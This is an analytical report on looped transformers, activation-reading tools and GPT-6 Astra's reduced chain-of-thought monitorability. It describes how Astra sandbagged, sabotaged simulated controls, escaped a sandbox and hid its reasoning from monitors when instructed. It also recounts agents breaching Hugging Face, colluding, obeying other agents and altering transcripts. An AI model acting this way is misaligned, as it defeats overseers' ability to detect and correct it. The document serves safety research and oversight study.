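The Jacobian lens gave clearer results on questions of fact. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran Huginn for 16 loops on the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" was the top-ranked token by the second or third loop and remained readable in the last. Each lens worked only for the one or two loops before the point it was fitted to, so they needed a series of lenses.

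Huginn seems to keep recomputing such an answer instead of storing it. When the researchers stopped feeding the encoded prompt back in from the eighth loop onward, the answer's median rank across their test prompts worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance. A monitor therefore has many chances to read the answer, but a fact that the model works out early and then maintains is much easier to read than a long argument that changes from loop to loop.

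Training affects how readable the states are. In Huginn, the logit lens's top token matched the model's next word at 15–25% of positions throughout the loops. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, and its match rate was 64–71% at those points but only 1–7% partway through a loop. A developer could therefore make a looped model's states easier to decode by training it to predict the next token at the end of every loop, though a readable guess at the next word may reveal little about why the model chose it.

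Lists of tokens can still explain some mistakes. Wang and Reid asked two models, Ouro and Huginn, what currency a boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. "Euro" was prominent in its second loop and then faded, while "Italy" grew stronger. Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states.

But because the researchers already knew the right answer, they could interpret the fading of "euro" as the model dropping a wrong one. A written argument, such as "Italy adopted the euro in 2002, so the earlier currency must have been the lira", would show how the ideas relate, which of them the model accepts, and why. For the delivery-charge agent, a readout of "test", "fail" and "7.40" would fit either an honest repair or a plan to special-case the test. "Delete" and "backup" could come from a plan to delete the backup or from a decision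 to keep it.

Decoding a token also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped models, therefore combines the logit lens with experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Written reasoning can be unfaithful too, but it at least makes a connected claim that an overseer can check against what the model does.

### Anthropic's assessment and what activation monitoring requires

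Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. The team has found translating activations into text more tractable than completely explaining a model's mechanisms, and its translation tools now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer that gave up readable reasoning today would therefore lose its main source of evidence and have to rely on one that Anthropic treats as secondary.

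Monitoring activations also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and outside evaluators of closed models usually don't. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so evidence the agents had not written, such as activations, would have been valuable. But METR could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. He suggests that outsiders could run a smaller open model on the same inputs and read its activations instead, but these might differ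 from the closed model's at the point that matters.

Even overseers who have the weights need to test their tools on cases where they know the answer. When Wang and Reid fitted a single Jacobian lens to the end of Ouro's computation, it showed little but punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses fitted to each loop showed that relevant concepts were present from the second loop. Without known examples, the researchers could have taken the first lens's failure as evidence that the model's state held no relevant concepts. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that Anthropic's researchers have since improved the lens by fitting it separately to groups of similar activations and discarding groups that give poor readouts.

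Deliberately misaligned models provide a more demanding check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate one, and those with access to the translations did better than those using other methods. Researchers can also change the activations and observe the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 test scenarios, but in more than 80% of them its output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with this suspicion, harmful actions occurred in up to 8–9% of cases, while random changes had no such effect.

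A method that passes these checks may still fail against a model that has learned to avoid it. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers who reward a model for satisfying a probe could therefore repeat the mistake OpenAI demonstrated with the chain of thought.

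Long agentic tasks also make unwritten reasoning harder to read. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The volume of data is part of the problem. Even one set of 8,192 activations per layer for each token would add up to about 52 billion numbers in a 64-layer model over a 100,000-token session. Overseers would have to decide in advance what to record or translate, and might miss an important step.

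Progress could be faster than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier work made networks look more tangled than they are. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the results for the largest models come from preliminary audits. If he is right, overseers could describe activations better, but they would still have to work out how thousands of neurons together produced a decision late in a long task.

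## GPT-6 Astra: what is known of its design and what tests found

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, also called looping. According to the article, the technique improved the model's performance but meant that it would reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI staff publicly disputed the alarm, and the company released the model on 3 September with a long system card.

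### What OpenAI has confirmed about the design

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) outlines how reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, but doesn't cover layers or loops. OpenAI's staff came closer to confirming the report in their replies to it. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. This implies that Astra does some looping. Pachocki promised to give more details later.

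After the release, Pachocki said that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by Raschka with an added introduction. OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4, a 2023 model, secret, so this rough limit can't be converted into a number of layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could pass each token through as many as 200. It could do that by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times, but an ordinary model with 200 layers would also meet the limit.

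These statements don't specify which layers Astra repeats, how many times, or whether training ever used more loops than the released version does. They also don't establish whether an early loop can read what a late loop stored for previous tokens. If it can, a limit on the layers per token would be much less reassuring. No published account suggests that Astra works this way.

Astra uses looping but still writes a chain of thought. The system card reproduces several examples, and most of OpenAI's monitorability tests depend on the chain of thought. Some early coverage overstated how much looping hides. Kahn, for example, wrote that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

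### Less evidence in the chain of thought

OpenAI concluded that Astra is substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models. The company used an updated version of its 2025 test suite, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. It gave the monitor the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. Astra scored higher only when the monitor saw just the actions and outputs.

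Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often left out or softened the evidence a monitor needed, or wrote little or nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length. Customers, however, choose a level of reasoning effort rather than a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

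Length doesn't explain the whole gap between Astra and Sol. One test gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by breaking a rule. When Astra broke the rule, it often described the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol more openly described it as getting round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes part of the gap to the monitor's threshold for classing reasoning as suspicious.

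In another test, the experimenters added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them, even when Astra reasoned at length. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. This helps anyone who reads only the answers, and is one reason Astra scored higher when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning.

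Other parts of that higher score are less encouraging. In a test where both models secretly passed on confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid them in more conspicuous places, though OpenAI notes that it was no less inclined to hide them. On two other tests, Astra scored higher because the monitor made mistakes about Sol.

UK AISI, which tested Astra before release, found that its reasoning was more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's. People could generally still follow it, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning. UK AISI also found that the reasoning summaries available to ordinary users were sometimes missing, and that on long simulated hacking tasks this happened in up to 80% of cases. Outside monitors that rely on the summaries would be unable to check the model's reasoning in those cases.

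### Control over the reasoning text

Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking at following instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. On CoT-Control, OpenAI's test of this ability, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Sol complied in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In UK AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

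The increase appeared across all eight kinds of instruction in CoT-Control, not just those about style. In one example, OpenAI asked the models to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction and then named a candidate answer anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. The question was about a historical fact, which Astra could probably recall without working it out. When a model doesn't need the text to reach its answer, the text can reveal very little.

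Reinforcement learning had not increased controllability in this way in earlier models. OpenAI was still looking for the cause and was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

### What happened when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection

Controllability is only a warning sign, so OpenAI also tested evasion directly. It gave Astra a harmful task, usually told it to keep the task hidden, and removed those instructions from what the monitor saw. The results therefore show how well Astra can evade a monitor when asked, not how often it would do so on its own.

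The clearest change was in sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought still caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of software tasks.

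A wrong answer looks the same whether the model is ignorant or pretending, so seeing the model's actions as well doesn't help much. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice test, whether or not the model was told to hide it, so this weakness existed before Astra. On the software tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagged attempts, and only 2.1% when Astra was trying to evade it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

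Sabotage is harder to hide because it requires incriminating actions. OpenAI asked the models to do a normal coding job and secretly weaken a simulated version of the company's controls. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought, particularly when it had step-by-step guidance and when it reasoned less. A sensitive monitor that also saw the actions caught almost every attempt.

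That monitor was tuned for this setting and allowed to raise many false alarms, so a developer might not be able to run it on all of their traffic. Against the production system, Astra sometimes kept an alert's priority too low to page the security team. OpenAI expects to improve how the system prioritizes alerts.

In a similar test, Astra had to escape a restricted environment and disable a monitoring process. It often evaded the monitor that read only its reasoning, but never the one that saw everything. It was caught more often at higher reasoning effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention what it was doing.

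One experiment came closer to measuring inclination. OpenAI told Astra to attack an out-of-bounds system, and a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that such a monitor was present and could not see tool calls or outputs. Astra wasn't asked to hide anything, but it wrote far less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts had no chain of thought.

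The message told Astra exactly what the monitor couldn't see, which is a stronger influence than knowing that it is monitored. In the multiple-choice sandbagging test, telling Astra only that its reasoning was monitored had little effect. A monitor that saw everything caught all the attacks on the out-of-bounds system.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can use steganography, which here means hiding necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It gave the model secret maths problems to solve during software tasks, each of which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with full access detected this every time. The monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. The result still suggests that Astra can't do long calculations in secret, and OpenAI believes the risk of evasion may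 be largely confined to tasks that need no chain of thought.

### How much Astra can do without a chain of thought

Outside estimates suggest that many such tasks are no longer easy, which makes that limit less reassuring. UK AISI measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon (the length of problem a model solves half the time without chain-of-thought reasoning) at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

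According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the institute's December report put Astra's figure at about 40 minutes and the highest for any earlier model at about 6 minutes. The two comparisons imply a seven- to ninefold increase. UK AISI warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same team, which earlier studied no-CoT capability in "Think Fast", had estimated a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra has probably reached roughly that level in 2026.

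The range is wide because many of the questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the suite had too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. The success curve was therefore nearly flat. Rearranging the formula the team uses gives

*h* = *t* × exp( (1/*k*) × ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) )

where *p* is the success rate on questions that take a person time *t*, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the horizon. On the main set of short-answer questions, *k* was only 0.276. If Astra solves 68% of ten-minute questions, the horizon comes out at about 150 minutes. At 63%, it would be about 70. An error of five percentage points can therefore halve the estimate.

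To make the curve steeper, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra scored zero on all of them. This raised *k* to 0.554 and cut the central estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. The published range is the confidence interval from this version.

The assumption is plausible because Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary. With three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes and the interval ran from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's success barely varied, and adding no imaginary ones, gave an estimate of 9 minutes. This is probably too low because it leaves out many of the tasks Astra does best.

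The estimates are much more stable under a stricter standard, which requires Astra to complete tasks 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, every version of the central calculation gives a task length of between one and two minutes at that success rate. This figure may be more relevant to sabotage than the longer one, because a hidden plan with several steps would need most of its steps to succeed.

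Differences in method also make it harder to compare Astra with older models. The team used a new prompt that was better at getting Astra to answer immediately, and took one answer per question instead of the eight it had taken before.

In a further experiment, the researchers added meaningless counting tokens to the prompt. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. Extra tokens allow a transformer to do more computation in parallel. A model can therefore benefit from text that contains no useful information for a monitor, although the extra tokens lowered Astra's performance on one of the scheming tests.

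OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn reasoning off, but the concern remains because Astra sometimes leaves its chain of thought empty even with reasoning turned on.

### Why the results don't isolate the effect of looping

Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't show how much looping contributed, because OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, among other things. To measure the effect of looping, researchers would need two models with the same data and training, one looped and one not. OpenAI's November study found that better prediction of text and some architectural changes both improve no-CoT reasoning, so either could account for part of Astra's gain.

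OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the increase in controllability. It found that no-CoT capability rose along with controllability, but it offers no similar assurance about that capability in the card's section on monitorability.

Looping should help most with problems that require one step after another, and Astra's gains only partly fit that pattern. "Think Fast" found large improvements on many such problems. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 44% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra on questions about cause and effect, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But sudoku also requires long chains of deduction, and the score there rose only from 25% to 31%. The gain was larger on graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, where the score rose from 64% to 89%.

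Pachocki's limit on depth also suggests that looping is not the whole explanation. If no current frontier model has more than twice GPT-4's depth, most of the growth in no-CoT horizons since GPT-4 probably came from models using their layers better. However, Astra's jump was unusually large, and even doubling the depth might make some problems solvable all at once.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. According to 华尔街见闻, he thinks Astra writes less because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less. He notes that Luna, a sibling of Sol, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

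This is a reasonable explanation for the shorter reasoning, but the loss could still be harmful. Based on OpenAI's 2025 experiments on model size and reasoning length, Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna, whatever its architecture.

### Alignment results

Astra misbehaved much less than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI ran the first three tests below at maximum reasoning effort and built the first two after Astra's training finished.

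| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an out-of-bounds system during a very hard hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in workplace software, without a policy on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |
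| The same, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra was also more honest than Sol about its work. At maximum effort, Sol misled users about coding tasks four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to omit that its search tool was unavailable. These tests are designed to provoke failures and run without the usual safeguards, so the rates don't apply to normal use.

To get closer to normal use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model continued the same conversations, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, as with deleting cloud data without asking.

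Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (0.135%). Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra, though Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often. In one of Astra's serious cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

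Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved well because it was being watched. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, serious flags still fell by about 57%. However, this check misses cases where a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation from the chain of thought. Astra's chain of thought reveals less, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed misbehaviour. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests of restrictions and workplace software depend on what the model did and also show large improvements.

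Results from outside testers were more mixed. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

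UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations of hard cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets more often than its predecessors Sol and GPT-5.5 did. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In some runs, it created fake identities.

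Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how far the result applies to real systems. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to provoke such attacks, its chain of thought always discussed what the task allowed, and it often went ahead with the attack anyway. A monitor reading those chains of thought would have seen evidence it could act on.

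## GPT-6 Astra: how OpenAI and its critics weighed the trade

OpenAI has defended Astra's design mainly by arguing that looping reduced monitorability only slightly. It has not published an estimate of looping's benefits. Many critics came to accept that Astra still does its long reasoning in readable text, and worried more about what OpenAI or a competitor would build next.

People on both sides had earlier urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that made this case, as did three critics of the design: Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

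### OpenAI's case

A few hours after The Information's report, Pachocki wrote on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In the post, reproduced in the online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he gave the factor-of-two comparison with GPT-4's depth. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

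Pachocki set out those reasons on 6 September in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). The essay starts from the lack of a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to unfamiliar situations. Developers therefore have to check by observation, and he thinks the ability to do so is arguably even more important than the alignment methods.

OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking its models is to monitor their chain of thought, which it tries not to grade. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good. He concedes that chain-of-thought monitoring doesn't cover misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

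He gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between what it grades and what it leaves alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

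Pachocki hopes to reverse some of this, partly by giving monitors access to activations as well as text. But he expects insufficient confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, and argues that developers must scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wants governments, outside auditors or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

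He sees defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because he expects that other people's AI systems will soon be able to attack most computer networks. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI had by then slowed some of its work, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards.

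The essay doesn't discuss looping, but under its principle, a design choice that makes monitoring less reliable needs a strong justification unless the effect is very small. OpenAI's case for Astra therefore depends heavily on whether a factor of two in depth counts as small.

### Is a factor of two small?

In his best-known warning, Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). But he also noted that OpenAI seemed to have limited the technique and that Astra would still need written reasoning. He mainly feared that later models would reason almost entirely in activations.

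After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt welcomed the figure but asked three further questions:

1. Could OpenAI easily run Astra at much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without text, or to get past a monitor that reads its text, a large or above-trend jump?
3. Does the design make it natural to increase depth enormously in a future training run?

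He said he would be much less concerned if Astra used only a few loops and gained little from more.

OpenAI has not publicly answered the first question. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post.

UK AISI and the "Think Fast" team both estimate that Astra's no-CoT time horizon is several times as long as Sol's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a similar result on a narrower test, in which models had to follow a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, without writing anything down. Astra got half the problems right at a chain length about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. Doubling a model's depth should, by itself, roughly double the number of such steps it can take. The rest of the gain could come from better use of each layer or from a path not included in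 Pachocki's figure, such as a cache shared between loops, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

On the third question, two to four loops seem to be the most efficient choice for now, judging by the published looped models. But those models are far smaller than Astra, and the prospects for deeper looping are a key uncertainty, according to the online analysis.

Even a complete set of answers would not settle how much depth is safe. The researcher Fabien Roger had earlier proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. By his rough count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the model could loop 250 times and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another author of the 2025 paper, thinks such limits are far too high, and he called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound".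 He had asked experts in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics behind the depth argument, and their shared view was that a limit has to be very low to rule out much.

Some rough figures in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* point in different directions. In the "Think Fast" data on open models, 1.3 times as many layers went with twice the no-CoT time horizon. If that relation held for Astra, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six:

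2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

This probably overstates the effect of depth, because deeper models tend to be larger in other ways too, and repeated layers may add less than new ones. Joey Yudelson's separate, rough estimate is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks.

Pachocki's figure is good evidence against the original fear that Astra could think at great length between words, provided no path was left out of the count. It doesn't show that the added depth was harmless. GPT-4's depth is also a weak safety standard, since newer models can do far more with the same number of layers.

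### Whether others will go further

Shlegeris was extremely concerned by the reports and warned that pushing the technique further could massively increase the recurrence and destroy the value of monitoring the chain of thought. Others worried about the example OpenAI was setting. Kahn reports that before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

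OpenAI's staff largely shared the critics' fear of a race but disagreed with them about what might start one. They worried that if competitors wrongly believed OpenAI had given up readable reasoning, those companies would have less reason to protect their own. This was a fair complaint about the first reactions, and several critics revised their views. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, called the clarification "great news", though he still wanted companies to go no further until they had better tools. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, wanted the leading developers to commit never to train a large model whose reasoning people could not monitor.

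In Astra's system card, OpenAI commits not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that alignment carries over to new situations. The card doesn't specify the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell when the company had reached it.

Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because a given amount of misalignment does more harm as models become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it will soon constrain irresponsible developers too, since few customers would want an unreliable system that nobody can check. That would weaken the incentive to race, but only if the problems become obvious before developers have committed to deeper designs. Still, Mowshowitz doubts that developers will keep depth low if more depth works better.

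OpenAI's replies don't resolve the fear of a race. A statement about one model's depth can't bind the next model or another company, and OpenAI's own staff asked for the same kind of agreement that the critics wanted.

### How long readable reasoning can last

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI questioned whether developers should treat readable reasoning as a principle. He argued that it was always too fragile to be an acceptable last line of defence, and that strategies that depend on it will eventually fail. He thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile so far, but that it was unwise to coordinate the whole industry around something so brittle. He wanted the field to look well beyond the chain of thought for ways to make models understandable. He declined to confirm or deny the reports about Astra's design.

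Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that even if a safeguard is likely to break one day, that is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. He also disputed that the safeguard was fundamentally unsound, since researchers had developed ways to measure how far they could rely on it.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed with Achiam and predicted that within a year monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as those that read the chain of thought. Greenblatt doubted this and said that even if it came true, the reason could be that the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value for monitoring, which would not be reassuring.

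Achiam's forecast is plausible, and Pachocki also calls the method fragile. The forecast is a reason to spend more on alternatives, but not to give up legibility now. Even Anthropic doesn't yet treat its activation-based tools as a main defence. If the safeguard lasts two more years, developers could also use it to test its replacement by comparing what a new tool finds with what the model wrote.

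### Evidence of alignment that depends on readable reasoning

Astra's system card treats the model's alignment as the main protection against harm, and monitoring as a source of visibility and an extra layer of defence. Mowshowitz objected that some of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitors that read its chain of thought, so fewer flags could partly be due to the monitors missing more.

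OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks shows how much this could matter. OpenAI has not published the share of serious cases its monitor missed, so the detection rates here are invented:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases flagged | 73 | 34 |
| Assumed detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| Implied number of serious cases | 81 | 49 |
| Implied number missed | 8 | 15 |

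On these assumptions, serious misbehaviour fell by 40%, less than the 53% drop in flags, and the number of missed cases nearly doubled. If the monitor had caught only 42% of Astra's cases, the drop in flags would have reflected no fall in misbehaviour.

Mowshowitz accepts that his objection doesn't undermine the tests that recorded what the models did, though he has other doubts about those tests. The objection therefore weakens the estimate of how much better Astra behaves, but not the conclusion that it behaves better in OpenAI's tests.

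He also disputed OpenAI's suggestion that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. On a task that does need one, a model could still write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. OpenAI's test with secret maths problems doesn't settle this, because all the reasoning those problems required was incriminating. It is not known whether harmful plans usually require incriminating text.

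### What the Hugging Face breach showed about oversight

The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach is the best public example of what overseers can learn from readable reasoning. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit flaws in software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the raw chain of thought. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators could have established much of this from the more than 70,000 messages alone.

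The reasoning was most useful for identifying the agents' motives. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the test's automated scorer, 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 showed a wish to help other agents or the group. Many agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers because of how the agents had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator who saw only the break-in could easily have assumed that they were after the answers.

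The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A record of its actions alone would show a delay and then an attack, and the delay could have had a technical cause. The agent's reasoning points to a specific fault, a willingness to accept orders from other agents, which OpenAI is now building training tasks to correct.

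Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He has said that the investigation relied heavily on the chain of thought and would have been much worse without it.

OpenAI also went back to the reasoning its models had written during training and found warning signs there. According to its technical report, during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed their computing environment for ways round its limits, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

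The transcripts were available but hard to read because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits over six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to Sol, which made mistakes. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

#### Whether a monitor would have stopped the breach

OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert that led to the discovery actually came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. One of the main findings of OpenAI's technical report, according to Fortune's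 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), is that the company did not know about the breach for about a week.

The monitors had mostly covered coding agents that OpenAI's staff used, along with many of its large training runs. Korbak said publicly that the company had mistakenly trusted its isolated test environments to prevent harm outside them. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Mowshowitz agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity.

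OpenAI's estimate may still be somewhat generous. During the investigation, the company used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitor it could have run in July might have done worse. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and METR did not check the claim.

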